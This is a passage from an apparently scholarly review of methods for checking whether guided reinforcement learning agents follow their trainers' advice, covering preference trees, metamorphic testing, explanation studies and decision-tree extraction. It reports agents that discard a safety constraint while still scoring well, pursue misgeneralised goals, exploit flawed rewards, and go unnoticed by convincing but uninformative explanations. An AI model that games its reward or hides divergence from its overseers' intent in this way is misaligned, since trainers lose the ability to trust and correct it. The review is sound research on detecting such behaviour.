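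The proof uses gambles. Suppose the human scores every place in the hospital from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and a waiting area scores 0.6. In the first environment, the robot can stay in the waiting area forever or take a gamble that sends it forever to the best place with a 55 per cent chance and to the worst with a 45 per cent chance. The robot should stay. In the second environment, the chance of the best place is 65 per cent, and the robot should gamble. If it makes both choices, its own score for the waiting area, on the same scale, must be between 0.55 and 0.65.

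Each of the other places has its own pair of gambles in the same two environments, so two policies give approximate scores for all of these places. The margin on each side is ε(1 − γ)/2, which is 0.05 when γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, as in the example.

This result does not require the robot to use the same features as the human, or even to have a reward that is a weighted sum of features. But the tester must build both environments and observe what the robot would do in every state. The proof also divides by the difference between the robot's highest and lowest rewards, which tacitly excludes a robot whose reward is the same everywhere. Such a robot could pass the test by chance and then do anything afterwards, just as the all-zero reward could pass the naive test.

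A greater difficulty is that the two environments differ only in the odds of the gambles. A fixed neural network that receives only the current state has no information about those odds, so it would choose the same action in both environments and fail the test, whatever its trainer had taught it. The test suits agents that make a new plan, or retrain on their own reward, whenever the environment changes, but not most of the guided agents described so far, whose policies are fixed once training ends.

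### Different beliefs, same priorities

An agent with the right priorities may still behave unexpectedly if its beliefs are wrong. A robot with the correct 10-point penalty for a close pass would go straight on if it expected the patient to step aside.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study this problem for agents that know the effects of their actions in training and always choose what they believe is best. In their example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments. In training, treatment A works for 40 per cent of patients and treatment B for 60 per cent. The system then has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models of the disease fit all the training data equally well but make opposite predictions about these patients:

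| | Treatment A works | Treatment B works |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, first model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, second model | 80% | 40% |

An observer who knows that a system's goal is to cure patients can't predict which treatment it will choose under a new condition, even with unlimited records of its past decisions. Bellot and colleagues show that past behaviour can sometimes rule out particular decisions, more easily when that condition was already common in training. This is a reason to test the hospital robot under unusual conditions even when its priorities are known, because questions about priorities don't reveal what it predicts people will do.

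### How advice becomes a reward

A trainer who gives advice often has less control over the agent's priorities than value alignment verification assumes. An engineer has already written a task reward, and the learning algorithm may use the trainer's advice only to earn more of that reward. Advice-conformance verification is meant to show the trainer how much of the advice the agent accepted.

The usual way to include advice is reward shaping, which adds an extra term to the task reward. An arbitrary extra term can change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping avoids this by giving each state s a potential Φ(s) and adding

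F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Suppose that the potential is −10 beside a patient and 0 elsewhere, with no discount. The robot loses 10 points when it approaches the patient and gets them back when it moves away, so the close pass costs nothing overall. More generally, as Muslimani and colleagues show in their work on the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the extra terms cancel out over a whole trajectory except for one that depends on the starting state. The agent can't change where it started, so the ranking of its options stays the same.

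This protects the task from bad advice, but it also prevents good advice from adding a priority that the task reward lacks. If the task reward counts only steps, good advice can help the robot learn faster, but the best policy will still pass close to the patient. The classical guarantee also assumes a fixed potential, but Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that in current systems both the agent and the guidance tend to change during training.

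Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, let the algorithm decide how much advice to use. The agent learns from the shaped reward

R̃(s, a) = R(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a),

where R is the task reward, f is the advice in numerical form, and z is a weight that the algorithm learns. Training alternates between two steps. First, the policy improves according to the shaped reward. Then the weights change in whatever direction makes the resulting policy earn more of the task reward alone.

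In the corridor, suppose the task reward is −1 per step and the advice is −10 for a close pass. If z is 1, the 4-step direct route scores −4 − 10 = −14 and the 6-step detour scores −6, so the robot takes the detour. But following the advice lowers the task reward from −4 to −6, so the algorithm can increase the task reward by reducing z. Once z falls below 0.2, the direct route scores better than −6, and the robot passes close to the patient despite the advice.

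Hu and colleagues designed the method to do this, and it copes well with bad advice. When they penalised an agent for bringing a tilting pole closer to upright, the weights became negative, which turned the bad advice into good advice. But they also tested it with a safety constraint as the advice, rewarding simulated robots for keeping the average torque in their joints low. In some tasks, including two with walking or hopping robots, the method increased the torque instead. They explain that they cared only about the true reward, and by that standard the result was a success. A trainer who had meant the limit as a safety rule might see the robot's high return and conclude that it had followed the rule.

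### Preference trees

To correct that impression, Verma, Kharkwal and Kambhampati (2022), in *Advice Conformance Verification by Reinforcement Learning agents for Human-in-the-Loop*, propose showing the person two diagrams to compare, called preference trees, one of the person's advice and one of the agent's shaped reward.

The human's tree comes from a knockout tournament. The system samples states of the task and shows the person pictures of them in random pairs. The person picks the better state in each pair, and the system pairs the winners again until one remains. It then removes repeated entries so that each state appears once, above the states it beat. If A beats B, C beats D, and A beats C in the final, A is at the top with B and C below it, and D is below C.

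The system then converts the tree into numerical advice. States at the bottom receive a fixed negative reward, and the reward increases towards the top. A state missing from the tree receives a reward based on its similarity to those in the tree. This advice becomes f in Hu and colleagues' method, which trains the agent and learns the weights.

To build the agent's tree, the system repeats the tournament with the same first-round pairs, but this time the state with the higher shaped reward wins. If the agent's tree is very different from the human's, the algorithm has rejected or altered some of the advice. The system can build this tree at any point in training, so a trainer doesn't have to wait until training ends to check.

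Verma and colleagues tested the method on Humanoid, a simulated human-shaped robot that earns its task reward by walking. In the first case, the advice was identical to the task reward, and the two trees matched. This was an easy test because, if f equals R and the weight is a constant z, the shaped reward is (1 + z)R, which ranks states in the same order as R whenever z is greater than −1.

In the second case, a person advised the robot to stand straight, which conflicts with walking. The robot's return was still close to optimal, so someone who looked only at the return might have credited the advice. But the agent's tree showed that its shaped reward ranked bent postures above straight ones, contrary to the advice.

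Twenty people then looked at the two trees from the second case, and all recognised that the trees represented different preferences. The researchers told them that the first tree favoured a straight posture and asked whether they thought the second favoured a bent one. Seventeen of the 20 agreed.

The second question suggested the correct answer. Anyone who always answered "different" to the first would also have been right, because the trees really were different. The study would be more convincing if it mixed matching and non-matching trees and had participants describe any differences in their own words. Testing more than one task would also help, since all the results come from Humanoid.

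### A matching tree and a close pass

The method's main limitation is that the agent's tree describes the shaped reward, but the trainer needs to know about the policy. Training may not have produced a policy that follows the reward, or the policy may behave differently in states the agent has rarely visited.

A tree also ranks states without showing how much better one is than another. Suppose that z in the corridor has fallen to 0.1. An empty tile now has a shaped reward of −1, and a tile beside the patient has −2. The empty tile still ranks higher, as it would for the human, so the two trees match. But the direct route totals −5 and the detour −6, so the robot passes close to the patient. The trainer would see matching trees even though the robot ignores the advice whenever it faces this choice.

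The opposite mistake is also possible. A bent posture mid-stride may rank highly because the robot is moving fast, and the task reward would favour it even if bending itself did not help. A single disagreement in an early round can also change which states are compared later, so two trees may look very different as a result.

Comparing whole routes would avoid some of these problems. A tester could check whether the shaped reward favours the 4-step route or the detour, as in value alignment verification, and then run the policy to see which route the agent takes. The first check shows whether the reward still reflects the advice, and the second shows whether the agent follows it.

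### Related work in 2025 and 2026

Little work from 2025 or 2026 seems to apply or extend either method directly, and preference trees appear to have no published successor from those years. Researchers have instead developed ways to measure how well a reward agrees with people's preferences, and new ways for agents to take advice.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is the method most similar to value alignment verification, but it scores partial agreement instead of giving a pass or fail, and the human doesn't have to write down a reward. In the corridor, the human ranks the 6-step detour first, the 9-step detour second and the close pass last. The robot's reward reverses the last two, so it agrees with the human on two of the three pairs and disagrees on one, which gives a coefficient of (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. In a study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners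 chose the better of two rewards 93 per cent of the time when they could see the coefficient and 65 per cent of the time when they could not.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave 11 practitioners the harder task of setting eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft landing, then trained agents on the resulting rewards. Agents whose designers had seen the coefficient landed on the pad in 63 per cent of trials, compared with 20 per cent for the others. With only five or six designers in each group, these averages are very uncertain. Even with the coefficient, practitioners needed more than 40 adjustments on average, so the researchers developed a version that trains a reward model directly from preferences. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, this version captured different driving styles better than the standard training method.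 All this work concerns the reward rather than the policy.

Some newer ways of giving advice don't produce a shaped reward that a preference tree could describe. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025) lets people rate places on a grid from harmful to beneficial and accounts for how certain they are. The ratings directly change the agent's action probabilities. The paper reports that even uncertain advice substantially improves performance, but better performance does not show that the final policy still follows the advice.

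*Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) records advice in a form that is easier to check. The agent asks for help in the states where it is least certain how to act, and the expert answers with a condition and one or more recommended actions. In a submarine game, for example, the expert might advise moving up whenever oxygen is low, regardless of where the divers are. The agent treats this advice as a soft constraint and can depart from it if it proves poor. A tester could place the finished agent in many states with low oxygen and count how often it moves up. This would test the policy itself, and the tester could use the written condition to decide which details of the scene to vary.

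## Testing the agent in altered environments

A written condition such as "oxygen is low" makes it easy to decide what to vary in a test. If the trainer only took over from the agent occasionally, there is no written condition, so the tester has to find out which features of the scene determine the agent's actions. The usual method is to change one feature and keep the others fixed, as in the test with the hospital robot's amber light.

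Take the car that learned to slow down on streets with cyclists and painted cycle lanes, and suppose that its other training streets had neither. A tester can build the two combinations that it never met:

| What makes the car slow down | Cyclist, no paint | Paint, no cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| The cyclist | Slows | Keeps its speed |
| The paint | Keeps its speed | Slows |
| Either of them | Slows | Slows |
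| Only both together | Keeps its speed | Keeps its speed |

The top row shows the behaviour the instructor wanted. Identifying it requires both tests, because a car that slows for a cyclist on an unpainted street may also slow for paint when no cyclist is present.

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing, and use it when they can't specify the correct output for each input. They specify instead how outputs should be related:

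if r(x, y), then r′(P(x), P(y)),

where P is the program, x and y are two inputs, r is a relation between the inputs and r′ is the relation that should then hold between the outputs. For the car, y could be the same street as x without the paint, and the car should drive at the same speed on both. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, describe a tool for running such tests on reinforcement learning policies. They point out that satisfying a relation does not prove the program right. A car that never moves would satisfy this one.

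Metamorphic testing can also expose faults in how an agent carries out a task. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) applied it to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. The tests revealed poor-quality movements that checks of the final state, such as whether an object was in its container, largely missed.

### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of an agent that keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, a failure they call goal misgeneralisation. One of their agents learned CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. The reward was correct throughout, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers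 moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so a tester needs to know how often this happens. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava, rather than to seek the coin.

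The coin had always been next to a wall, so the original result could mean that the agent had learned either to run right or to run to the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested which by letting the agent pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept running right every time. However, the value network trained alongside the policy gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. A tester who used the value network to infer what the policy had learned to do would therefore have been wrong.

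Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem, but a small amount of variety is not always enough. In a maze game, an agent that had to find cheese near the top right corner kept relying on that location until the cheese could appear across a fairly large region.

In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line, and the researchers then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. This shows that the agent relied more on colour than on shape. Whether that was a mistake depends on what the trainer wanted, so with a guided agent, someone has to ask the trainer before counting the test as a pass or a failure.

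### Why easier tests tell more

If a car crashes in heavier traffic than it met in training, the crash may have been unavoidable. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) found that unavoidable failures are common. In a game about landing a spacecraft, they made up at least half of the failures in the tests.

They therefore compare each state s with an easier state t, such as the same stretch of highway with one car removed. Let F(s) be the probability that the policy fails from s, and F*(s) the lowest probability of failure that any policy could achieve. Removing the car can't make the task harder, so

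F*(t) ≤ F*(s) ≤ F(s).

If the policy fails more often in the easier state t than in s, so that F(t) > F(s), then F(t) > F*(t), and some of its failures in t must have been avoidable. Suppose a policy crashes in 2 of 50 runs with a truck ahead and in 15 of 50 without it. A driver who behaved as if the truck were still there would crash in only about 2 of those last 50, so the tester can tell that the policy is at fault without knowing the best way to drive.

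On a simple two-lane highway, where the researchers could compute which states were faulty, the method found an average of 553 of the 589 faulty states. It works best with small changes to the environment, because a policy that copes with heavy traffic will rarely fail on an empty road.

The proof shows that the policy made a mistake, but not which cue caused it. To identify the cue, the tester has to make a change that is easy for the agent to handle and that targets a particular cue.

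### Watching the wrong paddle

A well-known example comes from Pong, in which two players move paddles up and down to hit a ball past each other. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that agents positioned their paddle according to the opponent's paddle rather than the ball. The game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a short delay, so the two heights are over 99 per cent correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue.

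The researchers first noticed this in an agent whose policy they had converted into readable rules. The agent chose its moves based on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

There was no such warning with standard neural network agents. People often inspect these agents with importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the agent's action. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as we would expect for a good player. But a map shows only which pixels matter, not what the network uses them for. A player who looks at the opponent to aim away from it could produce the same map as one who looks at the opponent to locate the ball.

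To check, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The ball was still visible, but the agents' scores fell to the level of random play. In a second test, the researchers left the opponent visible but stopped it from moving after it returned the ball. This would hardly make the game harder for a person, but the opponent's paddle no longer showed where the ball was going.

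### Simpler games, lower scores

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of test to 17 Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They used a tool called HackAtari, which alters a game by changing values in its memory, to make 32 variations, most of them meant to be as easy as the original or easier. The standard agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games, or about 900 hours of play.

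To check that the variations were no harder, the researchers recruited 128 people for an online study of 15 of the games, using one variation of each game. Participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. Average scores rose in 13 of the games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it altered the maze.

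The scores of IMPALA, the most robust of the standard algorithms, fell by more than half in altered versions of 10 of the 15 games, and the other algorithms had even larger drops. The table gives some of the scores for IMPALA and PPO, another widely used algorithm. Pong scores range from −21 to 21.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stays still while the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
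| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped at the edge | 31 → 39 | 33 → 11 |
| Breakout, blocks turned red | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball turned red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Kangaroo, monkeys and coconuts removed | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The evidence is strong in Pong, where they knew which cue to disrupt, but weaker in some other games. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they tested two versions with stopped cars, which should make crossing trivial. PPO did badly in one and well in the other, while IMPALA did the opposite. No single cue readily explains both results.

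In Breakout, a network that fails to detect a red paddle may have a problem with vision rather than strategy. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive baby, but Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys earns more points. An agent that scores zero when the monkeys are removed has probably learned exactly what the reward encouraged, in which case the fault lies in the reward.

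The comparison with people is also biased, because beginners have more room to improve when a game gets easier than an agent already near the top score. This can explain why the agents didn't improve, but not why so many of them did much worse.

Agents that receive a list of objects and their positions did better than those that receive an image. SCoBots, whose readable rules had exposed the Pong problem, had the smallest overall drop in score, about 20 per cent. Their scores fell by less than 30 per cent in 9 of the 15 games. Changes of colour hardly affected the object-based agents, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops. An agent that is given the exact position of the opponent's paddle can still rely on it.

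### Tests of guided agents

The standard agents in these experiments learned from the game's score without human guidance, so the results do not show whether guidance prevents shortcuts. Few tests address this directly. In the most encouraging test, Delfosse and colleagues acted as the expert and removed the opponent from the list of objects their Pong agent received. After training, the agent could play both the original game and a version with an invisible opponent. In Kangaroo, they added a reward for getting closer to the baby, and the agent then completed the level every time, which unguided agents with high scores had not done.

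The Pong result also confirms that the game is playable without seeing the opponent, so the other agents' failure was avoidable. But the guidance worked because the expert already knew about the shortcut and could delete the cue. A driving instructor can't do the same by taking the wheel, because the paint stays in the car's camera image.

Agents that learn from demonstrations can pick up shortcuts. *Causal Machine Learning* describes a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever someone brakes. A policy that could observe the dashboard learned to brake only when the light was already on. It matched the recorded driving well but drove badly on the road. De Haan and colleagues propose finding the true cause of the expert's actions by letting the agent act in the environment, or by asking the expert about selected situations. More recent cases include robots whose actions depend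 on the camera's viewpoint and not on their instructions. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, each case has so far needed its own fix or repeated questions to an expert, and no fix has been shown to work for another case.

The problem also arises when the reward is learned from people's preferences. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that irrelevant features and errors in people's choices both made the learned reward worse. Agents that optimised such a reward moved into situations unlike the ones people had compared, where the predicted reward was high but the true reward was low.

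An agent can learn to follow its guide instead of pursuing the guide's purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, an expert bot often visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then substituted a bot that always chose a wrong order. The agent followed that one too and did far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could observe that it was losing points. The guide was a program, but a human trainer could probably create the same dependence. One proposed remedy is to train with a wider range of partners, so that following the partner is not always right.

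The driving studies of human takeovers described earlier tested their cars on new roads, which is a useful check of skill. They did not deliberately separate cues that had appeared together in training, so it is still unknown how often a car learns the instructor's reason for taking over and how often it learns an accompanying cue, such as the paint.

### Rules from the agent's own behaviour

All these tests began with a suspicion about a cue. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, presented at the 2025 IJCAI conference, start from what the agent already does. Their method has three steps:

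1. It records the agent for 600 episodes and extracts simple rules that describe its choices, such as "do not go north if there is a wall to the north". It discards rules that are less than 90 per cent accurate.
2. It generalises each rule using symmetries that a person has specified. In Pac-Man, rotating the rule above gives matching rules for east, south and west. On a highway, a rule about changing to the left lane gives one for the right lane.
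3. It runs the agent again and enforces the new rules, overriding any action that breaks them. If the average reward rises significantly, the agent had learned the right behaviour in one situation but not in equivalent ones.

The researchers tried this on six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks. Between 5 and 16 per cent of the generalised sets of rules revealed a weakness. Their statistical test allows up to 5 per cent false alarms, so the lowest figure is weak evidence on its own. Randomly generated rules revealed far fewer weaknesses in Pac-Man but more in three of the driving tasks, so the symmetries were less helpful there.

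Enforcing a selection of the successful rules raised the average reward in every task, usually by more than chance could explain. Training the agent for twice as long generally achieved much less:

| Task | Original agent | Trained twice as long | Rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small level | 1,024 | 1,018 | 1,269 |
| Pac-Man, full-sized level without capsules | 785 | 796 | 1,195 |
| Fast highway | 48 | 74 | 194 |
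| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |

The method can find places where a learned rule stops applying, but it measures a rule by its effect on reward. If giving cyclists room makes trips slower, enforcing that rule more widely could lower the reward, and the method would not reveal a weakness. A better test of a guided agent would be to generalise the trainer's own rule, place the agent in the matching situations and count how often it breaks the rule. For instance, if the trainer had only corrected the car for crowding cyclists on the right, the tester could mirror the street so that the cyclists appear on the left.

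### Unsuspected cues and unfamiliar scenes

Testers can break only the links they think of. Shah and colleagues note that training always contains many features that never change, and that it is hard to anticipate which will matter later. Software can do some of this work. Gross and colleagues had GPT-4 read a simulator's source code, find parameters such as gravity and the mass of a cart, and write tests that vary them. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* automatically derives easier states for classical planning problems. *Learning from the Test* (2026) criticises earlier methods for depending on relations that people design for each task, and proposes comparing behaviours instead. These approaches can search far more widely than a person can, but mostly for poor performance. They also can't vary something the simulator leaves out, such as the yellow vest worn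 by the hospital robot's trainer.

An agent can also fail because it does not recognise what it is looking at, as with the hospital robot and the patient under a blanket. When Shah and colleagues turned their sphere-collecting agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. This was a failure of skill and revealed nothing about the agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues made this distinction precise in a small grid by calculating whether a path was more likely to come from an agent pursuing some goal or from a policy with no goal. The probability that the agent was pursuing a goal was 99.99 per cent for a path that led to the goal's old position and 7 per cent for a path on which the agent got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

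A simpler precaution is to add a control test. If the car no longer slows for cyclists when the tester removes the paint, the tester can put the paint back and recolour the kerbs instead. If the car still doesn't slow, it is probably reacting to an unfamiliar scene. If it slows normally, the missing paint is a much better explanation for the first failure.

An altered simulation may not match what would happen if the same change were made in the real world. Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that Atari's stylised graphics may not represent realistic tasks, and that developers could start to tune agents to the published variations. A tester can delete a cycle lane from a simulated street, but real lanes fade unevenly, and cyclists may ride differently once the paint has gone. The tester could have a real lane covered on a closed test track, but each test would take much longer than a simulated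 one, so only a few cues could be checked.

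## Explaining the policy and proving properties of it

Altering the environment shows how a policy responds to the changes a tester thought of, but a tester can also examine the policy itself. Explanations produced after training give people an impression of what the agent is doing, while a policy in a readable form lets them follow each decision. A proof is the strongest check because it covers every situation in a mathematical model, including those nobody would think to test.

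### Naming an agent's goal

In the Pong experiments, importance maps gave no warning that the agents were following the opponent's paddle. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people could work out an agent's goal from a map or from three other explanations. ("XRL" stands for explainable reinforcement learning.)

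Four agents learned to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. One earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and the ghosts that the pills make edible, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it stayed alive, so it tried to die quickly. The 100 participants saw scenes from the game, each with an explanation of an agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each type of explanation received 400 answers, and guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time.

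| What participants saw | Correct answers | Correct when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 60.3% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% |
| Importance map | 22.5% | 24.4% |

With importance maps, participants did no better than guessing. For all four goals, their most common answer was wrong. They mistook the agent that was trying to die for a dot collector in 37 of 100 answers. They were still confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about maps, and only 24 per cent of those 188 were right. Their ratings of how easy the explanations were to use did not reflect their accuracy either.

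The forecast of rewards helped participants recognise only one of the four goals. They recognised the dying agent about half the time, because it was the only one with negative rewards, but were close to chance on the other three.

Maps and descriptions of the next action are at a disadvantage here because they explain only a single decision. The usual test for them is whether people can predict what the agent will do next. But *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an agent may take thousands of actions to reach its goal, so studying them one at a time may reveal little about its larger plan. The question about goals is closer to what a trainer needs to know, but this version was easy because participants chose among four very different goals. A hospital would have to distinguish a robot that slows for people from one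 that slows for an amber light.

### Convincing and faithful explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what determines the agent's actions, and convincing if people who see it believe they understand the agent. The confident wrong answers about Ms. Pac-Man show that an explanation can convince people without informing them, but not that the maps were unfaithful. As in Pong, a map can mark the right pixels and still mislead people about how the network uses them.

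A tester can check whether an explanation is faithful by changing the feature it marks as important and seeing whether the action changes. Counterfactual explanations make this check easy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes them as identifying which part of the input would have to change for the agent to act differently. For the car from earlier sections, a counterfactual might be "without the painted cycle lane, the car would have kept its speed". The tester can remove the paint in the simulator and see whether the car keeps its speed. Unlike in the tests in altered environments, software searches for the change, so the tester doesn't have to suspect the paint beforehand.

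Counterfactuals are still rare in reinforcement learning, and people can misread them too. Towers and colleagues describe a study by Huber and colleagues, whose software altered game images so that the agent would choose a different action. Participants then had to pick the two sources of reward that mattered most to the agent, and they did poorly but felt confident. This is probably because each counterfactual concerns one action in one scene, and several strategies could lead to the same change of action there.

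### Choosing which episodes to show

The video was the most useful explanation in the Ms. Pac-Man study, but nobody can watch everything an agent does. A policy summary is a small set of episodes that software chooses to represent the agent's behaviour. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, used a program to choose five episodes of a simulated car driving on a highway. The program trained a simple model on each candidate set of five and kept the set whose model best predicted the car's actions in other episodes.

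The car drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it only ever accelerated or only ever braked. The 160 participants watched either a good or a poor summary, then looked at pairs of paused scenes and chose the one in which they would take over from the car. Those who had seen the good summary chose significantly better (p = 0.02). The fault was crude and confined to one lane, so this result is modest evidence that summaries would expose subtler faults. In a pilot study, people paid too much attention to collisions. If a summary contained a crash, they tended to match it with other agents that crashed, regardless of the cars' speeds and lane changes.

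*Assessing Policy Updates* is closer to guided training because it tested whether people can tell if their own corrections helped. The 280 participants corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and had to avoid lava. After each of five rounds, the system searched a set of ready-made policies for the one that agreed best with the person's corrections so far. Participants then compared the old and new policies, except for a control group that was only told the agent had changed.

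In the control group, the new policy scored better in 74 per cent of cases on the board where the person had given feedback, but its average score across 18 boards improved in only 65 per cent. A policy that agreed with the corrections therefore did not always improve, particularly on other boards.

The other groups saw the two policies side by side on the same board, on a random board, or on the board where their scores differed most. When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the same board chose the better policy only 42.0 per cent of the time, less than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. People who saw the board with the largest score difference chose it 72.7 per cent of the time. Overall satisfaction was similar in both groups, but those who saw the same board gave higher ratings for how well they could see the effect of their feedback.

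Trainers who check an update in the most natural way, by replaying the situation they corrected, can end up satisfied with a policy that has become worse elsewhere. However, finding the most revealing board required a score that captured everything the participants were supposed to care about, and people often use guided training because they have no such score. Software could instead look for scenes in which the old and new policies act most differently and let the person judge which is better.

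### Teaching people to predict a robot

Schoolchildren often remember mathematics better after correcting someone else's wrong solution. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tried this method for teaching people the policies of two simulated robots, one of which delivered packages and lost points for crossing mud. All 39 participants watched the robots take their best routes. During practice, one group predicted routes on new maps, a second also explained its predictions, and a third criticised and corrected wrong routes based on common mistakes from an earlier study.

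The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the robots' routes, either immediately or a day or so later. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests while the control group got worse, but only 30 people returned for the second test, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

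The written explanations are more informative. Most people reasoned about costs, such as whether avoiding the mud was worth a detour, and they generally predicted better than people who copied the routes they had seen. This reasoning works when the robot is optimal for a few stable costs, as these two were. The behavior of a guided agent that has learned a shortcut may not fit any such set of costs, and a person who assumes it does could become confident in a wrong explanation.

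### Copying a network into a decision tree

When a policy is readable, people can read the agent's strategy directly instead of guessing it. In a decision tree, for example, each node tests a condition on the input, such as whether the ball is more than 5 units to the left, and each path ends in an action. Saulières lists 54 works on policies that are readable from the start and 34 on readable copies of opaque policies.

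Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced an influential copying method called VIPER. It has four steps:

1. Run the trained network and record each state and the action it chose.
2. Train a decision tree to predict those actions.
3. Run the tree. Its mistakes lead to states that the network never visited, so record what the network would have done there and add this to the data.
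4. Train a new tree on all the data, repeat many times, and keep the best tree.

Some mistakes matter more than others, so VIPER samples each state in proportion to

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the return the network expects from state s, and the second term is the return after the worst action available there. If the ball in Pong is about to pass the paddle, these might be 1 and −1, which gives a weight of 2. If the ball is far away, they might be 0.90 and 0.88, for a weight of 0.02. The tree then sees the first state a hundred times as often. With this weighting, a tree of 769 nodes achieved a perfect score in Pong. Without it, a perfect score took 7,967 nodes.

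Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because it is easier to prove things about them. They trained a network to play a simplified Pong, where the player only has to keep the ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The network got the maximum score over 50 games, and the 31-node tree copied from it also played perfectly. A program that checks logical formulas then found a case in which the tree loses. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The researchers added a node to correct this, and the program proved in under five seconds that the new tree never loses.

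The network did not make this mistake, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it made others. A proof about the tree therefore applies to the network only if the two act identically in every state. An engineer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the tree, which may perform somewhat worse. On a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes had a return of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

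A copy can also match a policy's actions while giving a wrong explanation of them. VIPER's tree for the full version of Pong received the position and movement of the ball and the agent's paddle, but not the opponent's paddle. The network it copied received the whole screen. If that network had relied on the opponent's paddle, as later researchers found in other Pong agents, the tree's explanation would have left this out, and its perfect score would have made the explanation convincing. A copy can help a trainer detect a shortcut only if its inputs include the suspected cue.

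Large trees are also hard to read. *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Carmel and Katz, 2023) found trees easier to inspect at a depth of about five, or at most 32 paths. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) copies networks into compact programs that people can edit, and reports that such edits corrected misaligned behaviour in Atari games.

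### Readable guidance and readable policies

Carmel and Katz used a tree to make the human's guidance readable, while the policy remained a neural network. An expert labelled recorded actions as desirable or undesirable, and a program generalised the labels into a tree. Engineers could inspect and correct the tree before retraining the agent with a penalty for actions the tree classified as undesirable. In three case studies, including the control of internet traffic, the retrained agent took such actions much less often, though its performance fell slightly in one. Reading the tree could show an engineer that the expert's labels had accidentally tied safe driving to painted lanes, but it would not show what the retrained network had learned.

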